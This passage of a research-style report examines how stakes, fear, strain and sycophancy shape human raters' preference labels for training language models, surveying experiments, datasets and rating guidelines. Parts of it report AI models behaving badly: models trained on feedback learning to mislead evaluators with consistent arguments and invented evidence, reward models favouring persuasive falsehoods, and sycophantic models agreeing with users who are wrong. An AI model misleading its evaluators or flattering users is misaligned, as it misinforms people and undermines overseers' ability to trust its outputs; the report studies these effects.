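The effect of an answer's tone is easily confused with the effect of a practical pressure such as high stakes. A rater may trust the painkiller figure in answer A partly because the answer sounds confident. Careful writers hedge more when mistakes are dangerous, so high-stakes answers will often sound less certain. An experiment on stakes therefore has to keep the tone constant, which Turri's bank stories did not.

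### How an overall impression affects the facts

Hosking and colleagues also had one group of raters check 900 answers for ten kinds of error and another group score the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score when the others stayed the same. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of answers.

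A low weight on factual errors could mean that raters don't much mind them or that they don't notice them. Raters missed many errors in the experiment on tone, so failure to notice them probably explains much of the low weight. In that case, telling raters that accuracy matters would help only if they also had time to check.

Raters' general impression of an answer also affected their judgment of its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different request. The statements in such an answer can still be true, and the researchers had told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Raters nevertheless marked these answers as factually wrong more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form a view of the whole answer and then expect a bad one to contain mistakes.

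Asking about accuracy separately does not guarantee that the answer will be independent of the rater's other judgments. If worry about an overdose makes a rater dislike answer A, her dislike may also lower her rating of its accuracy. Answering separate questions can also change the overall score. Overall scores from raters who had checked for specific errors were more closely related to nearly every kind of error than scores from raters who had not.

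Raters' overall scores also correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed, though Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply sound more assertive. They offer preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes models sound more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality, but the models also differed in other ways.

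### What raters expect the system to do

Raters who know they are training a system may choose what they want it to learn. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that these choices depend on how capable raters think the system is. Their example is a car that can reach its destination quickly along a cliff edge or slowly by an inland road. A rater who sees it complete both trips safely might prefer the cliff road if she expects the trained car to drive perfectly, and the inland road if she expects it to swerve.

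The researchers tested this with simulated driving. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car saved time by doing something, such as overtaking, that would be dangerous if it made a mistake, while the other drove more cautiously. Beforehand, some people watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. The researchers told everyone that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car.

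People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which means that in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the car drive well. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

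Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 in each group. It included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Seeing a crash might change how often someone feels extremely confident, so this filter could have affected the comparison. The crash may also have made people think about danger in general, although the participants' written comments suggest that the videos did change what they thought of this car.

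Participants did not answer any questions about truth. The videos most plausibly changed how likely they thought an error was, rather than how much errors mattered to them. They had learned something about the car, so preferring caution was a reasonable response to evidence rather than a bias.

Allowing for a model's likely mistakes when rating it could even improve the training. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs, using computer-generated preferences that assumed a certain level of clumsiness. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −7.4 on average if the simulated rater knew this, and −8.5 if the rater assumed perfect control. But when the agent moved at random only a tenth of the time, it did better with a rater who wrongly assumed perfect control. A rater who prefers the cautious painkiller answer because she expects the model to muddle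 doses elsewhere may similarly be giving useful guidance, though her choice would still be misleading as a report on whether A's figure is correct.

Changing the question can also change a preference when the items and the system stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid and collecting rewards. The vehicle in one clip may have gained more so far, while the vehicle in the other made better decisions. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards whichever of these criteria the researchers intended it to favour, although the effect was statistically significant only in some settings.

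According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, earlier work by Treiman and colleagues found that people often change their answers when they believe a system will learn from those answers, and sometimes override their own judgment to teach the system a norm they approve of.

### Asking raters for their reasons

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about raters' explanations of their preferences. Asking for these explanations is an obvious way to find out whether a preference came from doubt, worry or a wish to teach.

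Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public preference dataset and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier researchers had found it by swapping photographs of faces.

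People who don't object to the switch may still have noticed it. Wu found that in 69 of the 200 explanations, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen, which suggests that they remembered something of it. Another 71 explanations were too vague to assign to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". In 42, people defended the answer they had rejected by pointing to things that only it contained.

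One of these explanations cited accuracy. A participant comparing answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star had chosen one that mentioned the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it called Lucifer itself a planet, yet the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". The participant had either not noticed the mistake or not thought about it, and in either case "accurate" was a poor guide to why they had chosen the original answer.

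The conditions favoured this result because the page showed one answer with nothing to compare it to and required an explanation, whereas raters in ordinary preference work often just click and move on. AI models classified the explanations, though Wu reports that people checked the models' judgments of which answer each explanation matched. The experiment did not vary the stakes or the truth of a claim. It shows that raters may make up a plausible reason after choosing, so a rater who says she picked B "because A's figure looked wrong" may have picked it because A frightened her.

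Wu also tested the effect of wrong preference labels by deliberately reversing some and training reward models on the result. Reversing 10% at random lowered the models' accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. Which labels were wrong mattered much more. In the smaller of two models, reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners changed 23% of the model's preferences. Reversing the 30% with the narrowest margins changed 40%, nearly as many as reversing half of all labels at random. Practical pressure probably affects mostly close calls, as it may have done with the disputed meals, so even a modest effect on raters could matter to a reward model.

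### The same claim at different stakes

None of these experiments gave raters the same claim at low and high stakes and asked them to judge both whether it was true and which answer was better. A brief search found no experiment that did. The closest were studies of people making decisions with advice from an AI system.

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in X-rays of imaginary creatures. They judged 40 X-rays alone, then again with an AI system's suggestions, 12 of which were wrong. For some participants, the disease was mild, and a £1.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. For the others, it was life-threatening, and they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received the full £4.50 in the end.

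With AI advice, people in the high-stakes group spent longer on each X-ray but were no more accurate, and they agreed with the AI's wrong suggestions more often. When participants had diagnosed a case correctly on their own but the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the correct diagnosis 42% of the time at low stakes and 33% at high stakes. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

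In Johnson's published estimates, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time multiplied the odds of keeping a correct diagnosis by 3.09 at low stakes. At high stakes, the multiplier was 0.99 (3.09 × a high-stakes factor of 0.32), so extra time made practically no difference. This supports a weaker claim than Johnson's conclusion that under high stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated.

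The experiment changed the creature's danger and the participant's pay together, so it can't separate the effect of the claim's stakes from that of the rater's incentives. It is also unclear how much higher the stakes felt, since the median participant in both groups gave the task the top rating for importance. Johnson analysed accuracy and agreement with the AI system, not how readily people said "diseased". A deadly disease might have made people more willing to diagnose it without making them more accurate, and those measures could miss this.

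The result still complicates the idea that fear makes a rater reluctant to mark a claim "true". A rater who can't check a claim may respond to pressure by relying on the confident text in front of her, in which case danger would make her more willing to accept answer A's figure.

Participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) could decline to answer questions. In some conditions, they gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgment. By the threshold formula, answering was worthwhile only with a credence of at least 0.5. Among people without AI advice, the stakes did not significantly increase the use of "I don't know", but they increased the share of correct answers. Merely having AI advice available made people much less likely to suspend judgment. Again, participants were answering questions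 rather than comparing outputs.

A simple, direct test would show the same two painkiller answers to one group of raters as advice for a man with a fever and to another as help with a quiz. Both groups would also see other pairs in which the fuller answer contains a false claim. Each rater would give only a probability that the claim is true, a verdict on whether it is true, or a preference between the answers, so that one response could not influence another. If only the preferences differed between the groups, the stakes would have changed what people wanted from an answer. If the verdicts differed but the probabilities did not, the stakes would have changed how probable a claim had to be for raters to call it true.

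The test would need roughly 95 raters per version, each giving one verdict, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in "true" verdicts from 60% to 40%, which is about the size of the gap for meals and dogs. If the fall were only from 60% to 55%, which is closer to what Rose and colleagues found with the bank story, it would need about 1,500 per version.

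## What existing preference data and trained models show

Until someone runs such a test, most of the evidence about real ratings comes from choices raters have already made. Public datasets hold many thousands of these choices, on questions people actually asked, but nobody assigned the stakes at random. Questions about painkillers and questions about films come from different people, differ in how easy they are to check, and get answers in different styles from models. If raters choose the fuller answer less often on medical questions, the higher stakes may be the reason, but so may any of these other differences.

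Most studies of such data concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. Sycophancy matters here because raters have an incentive to favor answers that support beliefs they find comforting. If they reward answers for agreeing with them, the data partly reflect that personal interest.

### How well agreement predicts a choice

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, or closer to the beliefs that the user had stated or implied. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores built from the features:

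P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that best fits the raters' choices.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not in its training data. A large reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the features seem to capture much of what a reward model can learn from these choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although an authoritative tone was a better one in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. But no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs and was otherwise equal would be chosen at most about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

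The preference for answers that agree with the user is slight, and the regression can't explain it. Users are often right, in which case an answer that agrees with them is also correct. The regression controls for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it in 2023. Where GPT-4 missed an error in the disagreeing answer, the regression would attribute to agreement a preference that was due to accuracy.

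### Agreement when the user is wrong

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, dealt with this problem by also assessing the user's claim. An AI grader labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly agrees). In a validation test, the grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of items.

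The researchers applied it to three datasets. In hh-rlhf, crowdworkers acted as the user. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users choose between two models' answers to their own questions. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers, and the researchers split these choices into pairs.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points |
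|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and a little over 52% of the time in the third. Sharma's team had found an effect of similar size by another method. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Cheng and colleagues that found slightly more social sycophancy (excessive validation of how users like to see themselves) in the preferred answers of four datasets than in the rejected ones.

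Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. For valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or other people, it was only 3.4 points in hh-rlhf and slightly negative in Community Alignment, but 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. One possible reason is that Arena voters were defending their own views, while the crowdworkers were only playing a role. But the two answers on Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better in other ways. Being wrong about a quarrel with a friend is also quite different from being wrong about a drug dose, so these results may not apply to factual errors.

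The researchers also sorted the conversations by stakes. From low to high stakes, the gap in favour of agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in hh-rlhf, and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. These changes are the closest thing to a stakes effect in existing preference data, but the two large ones are in opposite directions.

The two datasets may differ because the stakes fell on different people. An Arena voter who asks a high-stakes question may be personally at risk, and the participants whom Engelmann's team threatened with shocks leaned towards the comforting answer. A crowdworker who plays a worried user faces no such risk and can calmly consider what might go wrong. However, the figures combine correct and incorrect claims. If high-stakes claims were more often correct on Chatbot Arena and less often correct in hh-rlhf,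 the same pattern could appear without any effect of stakes on the raters.

### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that you should wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each prompt had one answer that persuasively agreed with the user and another that corrected the misconception.

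The researchers first compared how the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the answers. Anthropic had trained this reward model on a mix of human and AI judgments. When the correction was a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", the persuasive falsehood scored higher for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time.

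Crowdworkers then compared the persuasive falsehoods with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and the researchers asked them only which answer was better.

These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions and had not asked the questions, so they had no belief of their own to protect, and choosing wrongly would not harm them. When they picked a falsehood, it was most likely because they couldn't tell it was false or found it more pleasant to read. People can therefore choose false answers fairly often without any of the practical pressures this report examines.

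The comparison also favored the falsehoods. For each misconception, the researchers had a model write 4,096 persuasive falsehoods and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, but they describe no such selection for the corrections. The 45% figure therefore reflects how well falsehoods do after an extensive search for a convincing one, not how often they win in ordinary use.

The ranking by difficulty raises a further doubt, because any true statement that the researchers mistook for a misconception would tend to land in the hardest group. A misconception counted as hard if Claude 2 gave it a relatively high probability of being true. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 266 misconceptions may be factual, and the hardest group does include arguable claims, such as the claim that processed and junk food has made human diets worse than they used to be.

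### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether raters agree with their own earlier judgments. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. It included three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. One person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

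Removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of the requests. In the analysis, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were on average 13.19 points higher than those of the less consistent half. According to the abstract, filtering moved the mean rating by over 13 points, but if both halves gave equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only half the difference between them, or about 6.6 points.

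Severe raters may look consistent just because they are severe, since someone who gives nearly every request 95 or more has no room to contradict herself by 15 points. Their higher ratings are therefore weak evidence that careless raters were hiding the true extent of the harm. There is no answer key to show which group judged better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted it, so inconsistent raters would be hard to screen out in advance.

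These are ratings of harm, and a person judging harm is supposed to think about consequences, so the results don't show that judgments about facts are equally unstable. But if rewording a request can move a person's rating by 30 points, a five-point effect of stakes will be hard to find in data where each rater judges each item once.

### Raters under strain

Inconsistency matters less if it is random, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest one reason they might not. Raters who work for long periods under stressful or distressing conditions may come to prefer different answers. If many raters work under similar conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

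The argument starts from the Bradley–Terry formula. Let p_s be the probability that a rater in state s prefers answer A to answer B. The reward model learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states that raters were in:

p̄(A preferred to B) = E[p_s(A preferred to B)]

Suppose calm raters choose the more soothing of two answers 50% of the time, and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the ratings, the soothing answer is chosen in 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58% of them. The reward model will score that answer about 0.32 higher. Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same mix of people would only make that estimate more precise.

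The proposal offers a hypothesis, five testable predictions, an audit method and a plan for a pilot study, but no data showing that strain changes preferences. It notes that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label it for safety, and that there is less about people who compare chatbot answers. It suggests that strain might carry over when the same workers do both jobs.

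Their audit would examine the responses of publicly available models for signs such as very early and very strong emotional validation. Even if it found these signs, strained raters might not be the cause, since developers may have asked for a warm style. A more direct test would give the same raters the same pairs early and late in a shift, and include some pairs with a known false answer. Public datasets rarely allow this comparison even after the fact, because they usually lack records of workload, breaks and what a rater had seen before. Strain also differs from high stakes, because it may only make raters miss more errors.

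### Answers that become harder to judge

A model trained on raters' preferences may learn to make the kinds of errors that raters don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by asking people to judge answers a model gave before and after this training.

In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. They also earned more for being right. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model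 built from Chatbot Arena votes.

| Task | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the model's answers were barely more likely to be correct, but people were more likely to approve them. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing.

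Other researchers later examined the code and argued that faults in the set-up explain much of this result. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check whether the answer was correct. The model being trained saw only the opening of the passage. According to a check with GPT-4o, that was too little to settle the question in almost nine cases out of ten. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could teach the model little except how to argue well.

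The critics repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model. When they supplied the full passages, used a newer model and improved the prompts, accuracy rose to about 70%. When they kept the newer model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the choice of model or the prompts had also contributed to the original pattern. The critics did not retest the other two set-ups or recruit human evaluators. In the programming task, the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, a milder fault. The original team replied that it set the limits to imitate hurried people who can't check a long article, and that cutting long inputs is common practice.

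The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence about the evaluators, because they really did judge the answers that came out, however odd the training had been. Their figures even allow a rough check on what went wrong. In the first row of the table, overall approval rose by 6.0 points and wrong judgments by 15.6. Suppose that half of the answers were correct both before and after training. If H is the share of correct answers that people approved and F the share of wrong ones, then

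change in approval = ½(change in H + change in F) = 6.0

change in wrong judgments = ½(change in F − change in H) = 15.6

Adding the two equations gives a rise of 21.6 points in F, the share of wrong answers the evaluators approved. Subtracting them gives a fall of 9.6 points in H, the share of right answers they approved. A more generous response criterion alone would have raised both shares, so sensitivity must have fallen.

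The evaluators had the same pay, accuracy bonus and time limit before and after the model's training, and they used the full three minutes in both cases. But the answers had become harder to judge. Wen and colleagues describe how arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and cited invented evidence that looked more convincing. The bonus did not protect evaluators from this. The man with the fever could face the same difficulty if a model learned to support a wrong dose with a well-chosen but fictitious statistic.

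### From a sycophantic model back to its raters

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o because of sycophancy and published a post-mortem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite this account when they warn that sycophancy can erode trust and reinforce false or harmful beliefs. The incident shows that sycophancy can get past a major developer's checks. But the rollback alone does not show how much people's ratings contributed to the problem, because it undid every change at once.

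Sycophancy can have several other sources. Sharma and colleagues found that two forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. They concluded that earlier training had probably contributed.

Training on an AI judge's scores can also make a model agree inappropriately, without any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained a small model on the scores another AI system gave under those rules. The rules for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training with rules that emphasized such values, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% after training with rules that emphasized the opposite.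 The effect is modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked 20 values likely to produce it. With values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

Finally, a model can become more agreeable without further training. When the same team placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase was almost identical for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) and medium-stakes claims (6.94 points). Without a profile, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across models. A model's sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about what its raters wanted, and even weaker evidence about whether danger or self-interest swayed them.

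### One choice with three possible causes

The raters' own choices are closer to the question, but they are also hard to interpret, because the dataset records the same vote whatever the reason for it. The man with the fever, for example, might believe he can safely take twice the maximum dose, ask a chatbot, and vote for an answer that agrees with him over one that corrects him. He may have suspected that the answer was wrong but cared more about its friendly tone. He may have been unable to tell which answer was right. Or he may have been so anxious for relief that he accepted a claim he would have doubted if he had been well.

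Changing his situation could separate these causes. If the only problem was that he couldn't check the answers, a reliable leaflet should change his vote. If he cared more about tone, he might read the leaflet, admit that the friendly answer was wrong and vote for it anyway. If the cause was his need for relief, he should judge the same claim differently when he asks on behalf of a character in a novel. Sorting old conversations into high and low stakes can't replace this last comparison, because the questions, answers and people also differ between the two groups.

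## Rating instructions and separate scores for accuracy

A developer can try to control raters' reasons in advance instead of guessing at them from the votes. One way is to tell raters how much accuracy should count. Another is to ask for a separate accuracy score, so that raters who worry about overdoses can express that worry in a different score.

### When the instructions include the stakes

OpenAI's instructions to the InstructGPT raters set two different orders of priority. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the raters who produced the training data put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, while those who judged the finished models put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. Putting them first in training would have raised difficult design questions. The model would have had to refuse some requests, the right amount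 of caution differs between applications, and the model might have learned to refuse innocent requests too.

As an exception, the evaluation instructions also let a less truthful answer win if it was much more helpful than the other, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not seem to belong to a "high stakes domain". Their examples of such domains included loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice.

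Suppose the rater finds answer A much more helpful than answer B but slightly less truthful, and that two answers about a film differ in the same way. The instructions then lead to these choices:

| Instructions | Film question | Painkiller question |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, helpfulness first | Fuller answer | Fuller answer |
| Final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness first, with the exception | Fuller answer | Cautious answer |

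In the final evaluation, a rater can choose differently on the two questions without changing her mind about any fact. OpenAI deliberately included the stakes in the preference, which is sensible if the aim is to learn which model helps more. But it would be a mistake to later treat a choice of B as evidence that A's figure is false.

The rule doesn't cover cases where the rater is unsure. If she has a credence of 0.85 that A's figure is right, she has to decide for herself whether that makes A "slightly less truthful" or much less. Fear could influence that decision. For borderline cases, raters were instructed to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Jackson holds that danger makes people cautious when it feels close. If so, imagining herself as the user might make the rater even more cautious.

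All 19 raters who answered a survey said the instructions were clear. But the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the instructions still left a good deal to individual judgment.

### Dangerous topics on the web

Google's contractors judge web pages rather than chatbot answers, and their instructions treat stakes more as a matter of degree. Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025) apply the term "Your Money or Your Life" to topics that could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. The September 2025 edition was still current in April 2026, according to TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a post on a search-marketing blog.

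OpenAI's exception applies to whole fields, such as medicine, whereas Google's categories depend on the specific topic. Advice on when to go to the emergency room clearly belongs to "Your Money or Your Life", advice on how often to replace a toothbrush may belong, and advice on how often to wash jeans doesn't. In doubtful cases, raters ask whether a careful person would consult experts to prevent harm, whether even minor inaccuracies could cause harm, and whether most people would be content to ask a friend. The maximum dose of a painkiller would almost certainly count as a "Your Money or Your Life" topic.

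Raters then apply a very high quality standard to pages on these topics. Two pages with equally small mistakes can therefore deserve different ratings if one is about tsunami evacuation routes and the other is about music awards. The rating is a normative label, like the verdicts on whether skirts broke the dress code, and doesn't measure how many of a page's claims are true.

The guidelines also address the rater's own interests by forbidding ratings based on personal opinions, religious beliefs or political views. Such a request can have some effect. Prior and colleagues' appeal for accuracy had some effect on partisan bias.

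Nvidia took a more drastic approach to dangerous topics in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for which more than 6,400 people helped to rate over 40,000 pairs of answers. Nvidia instructed them to flag, rather than rate, any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, whatever the user's intent. They had to exclude even a fictional conversation between a psychologist and a patient at risk of self-harm.

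Under these rules, nobody would rate the answers given to the man with the fever. That keeps raters' fear of overdoses out of the data, but it doesn't settle how a reward model should score medical answers. A model trained only on this dataset would have to generalize from safer topics, where raters may reasonably prefer the fuller answer.

### Giving accuracy its own score

Other developers have asked raters for more than one judgment. In 2022, DeepMind asked raters which of its dialogue model Sparrow's answers they preferred and, in a separate task, whether an answer broke a particular rule. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and colleagues asked raters to mark the passages in long answers that were irrelevant, false or incomplete. A rater who believes a figure in an answer is wrong can mark it, but one who only feels uneasy about the answer has to look for a passage to mark.

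In Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, raters scored each answer as a whole. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people in the United States rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated each answer on its own. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 people rated 21,362 answers on the same five scales. At least three people rated each answer, and they rated the two answers to a question one after the other.

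A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 outputs five scores instead of one. It learns to predict the ratings in the dataset, so a 4 for correctness can be interpreted on its own, unlike a Bradley–Terry score. The developer then chooses how to weight the scores. For one model, Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on a benchmark and found 0.8 for correctness, 0.65 for helpfulness, −0.4 for verbosity, and positive weights for the other two.

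Scoring accuracy separately resembles Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report probabilities and leave the decision to others. The rater reports how accurate an answer is, and the developer decides how much accuracy should matter, perhaps giving it more weight in medicine. This works only if raters can judge accuracy without being influenced by their overall opinion of the answer.

### Why the two scores nearly match

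In both datasets, raters who scored an answer high on correctness usually scored it high on helpfulness too. The table gives each score's correlation with helpfulness, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Score | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that the other can account for. In the first dataset, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues report that all four scores together account for 73.0%, so the other three add almost nothing. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for 89%, and a prediction of helpfulness from correctness would typically miss by only about 0.4 of a point.

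One explanation is that accurate answers really are more helpful. A wrong dose is no use to the man with the fever, however well the answer explains it. Wang and colleagues explain the rise between the datasets in a similar way. They argue that almost all the answers in HelpSteer2 were coherent, so accuracy mattered more in deciding which were helpful.

Part of the rise in the correlation is statistical. Correctness scores were more spread out in HelpSteer2, with a standard deviation of 1.27 instead of 0.99, and a wider spread raises a correlation even when the underlying relationship stays the same. By the standard correction, this alone would raise the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.90. Averaging several people's ratings also removes some random error, which raises the correlation further.

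The definition of correctness matters too. The scale's full name is "Correctness/Completeness", and an answer gets the top score only if it makes no false claims and leaves out no necessary details. Answer B never gives the maximum dose, so it could lose points for how little it helps the man, even if it contains no false statements. The form also has a box for "contains incorrect information" and another for missing key information. The first box is more useful than the score for judging whether an answer is true.

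A final possibility is a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of an answer influences her scores on particular qualities. A rough calculation suggests that the two scores share at least some errors. Suppose that correctness and helpfulness really went together perfectly. Random errors in the ratings would still keep the correlation below 1, provided that errors in one score were independent of errors in the other. After Nvidia had filtered the ratings, agreement between raters was about 0.79 for each score. If that is treated as the reliability of one rating, the average of three has a reliability of

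3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

and two such averages could correlate at no more than about 0.92. The reported figure is 0.94, so a rater who scores an answer too high for correctness probably tends to score it too high for helpfulness too.

That could happen without a halo effect, because a rater who fails to notice an invented statistic will honestly overrate the answer on both scales. Hosking and colleagues provide better evidence of a halo, since their raters marked answers as factually wrong more often when the answers belonged to a different question. Without a test of that kind, we can't tell from a correlation of 0.94 how much of the match comes from the answers and how much from the raters. One could change a single fact in an answer and see how both scores move, then change only the tone and see whether the correctness score moves.

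Scores for correctness and helpfulness can differ when the instructions clearly distinguish the two. In one of Nvidia's examples, the question is whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for both correctness and helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same content gets 4 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness.

### Changing the form

Asking raters for a probability would tell the developer more than a score does. Nvidia collected something similar for HelpSteer2 by also asking raters whether they were very confident, somewhat confident or unsure about their correctness rating. "Unsure" was for cases in which they couldn't verify key information. This distinguishes a rater who thinks A is wrong from one who has no idea. But it measures confidence in a score, not the probability that a particular claim is true, and a frightened rater may need more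 evidence before she calls herself "very confident".

A probability such as 0.85 leaves less room for this. A developer can also check whether about 85% of the claims that raters put at 0.85 are true. Krizan and Windschitl's review gives some reason to think that wishful thinking affects probabilities less than verdicts, although it wasn't about rating chatbot answers. A rater could still lower her number on purpose.

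The order of the questions might matter too. The HelpSteer2 instructions list helpfulness first, while the HelpSteer3-Preference instructions list correctness first and helpfulness last. The raters, answers and questions also changed between the two, so comparing the datasets can't show the effect of order. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had looked for specific errors gave overall scores more closely related to those errors. This is a reason to ask about facts first if the aim is a better-informed preference, but it doesn't show that the factual answers become more accurate. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, order made no significant difference to verdicts.

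If different people answer the two questions, nobody can adjust her view of the facts to fit a preference she has just expressed. But the person who judges accuracy still reads the confident tone of answer A and knows that a sick man is asking. A developer could instead show her only the claim that the maximum daily dose for an adult is a certain number of milligrams. She would have no tone to react to and less reason to think about the man. But she might also miss important facts, such as that he has liver disease and the adult maximum doesn't apply to him.

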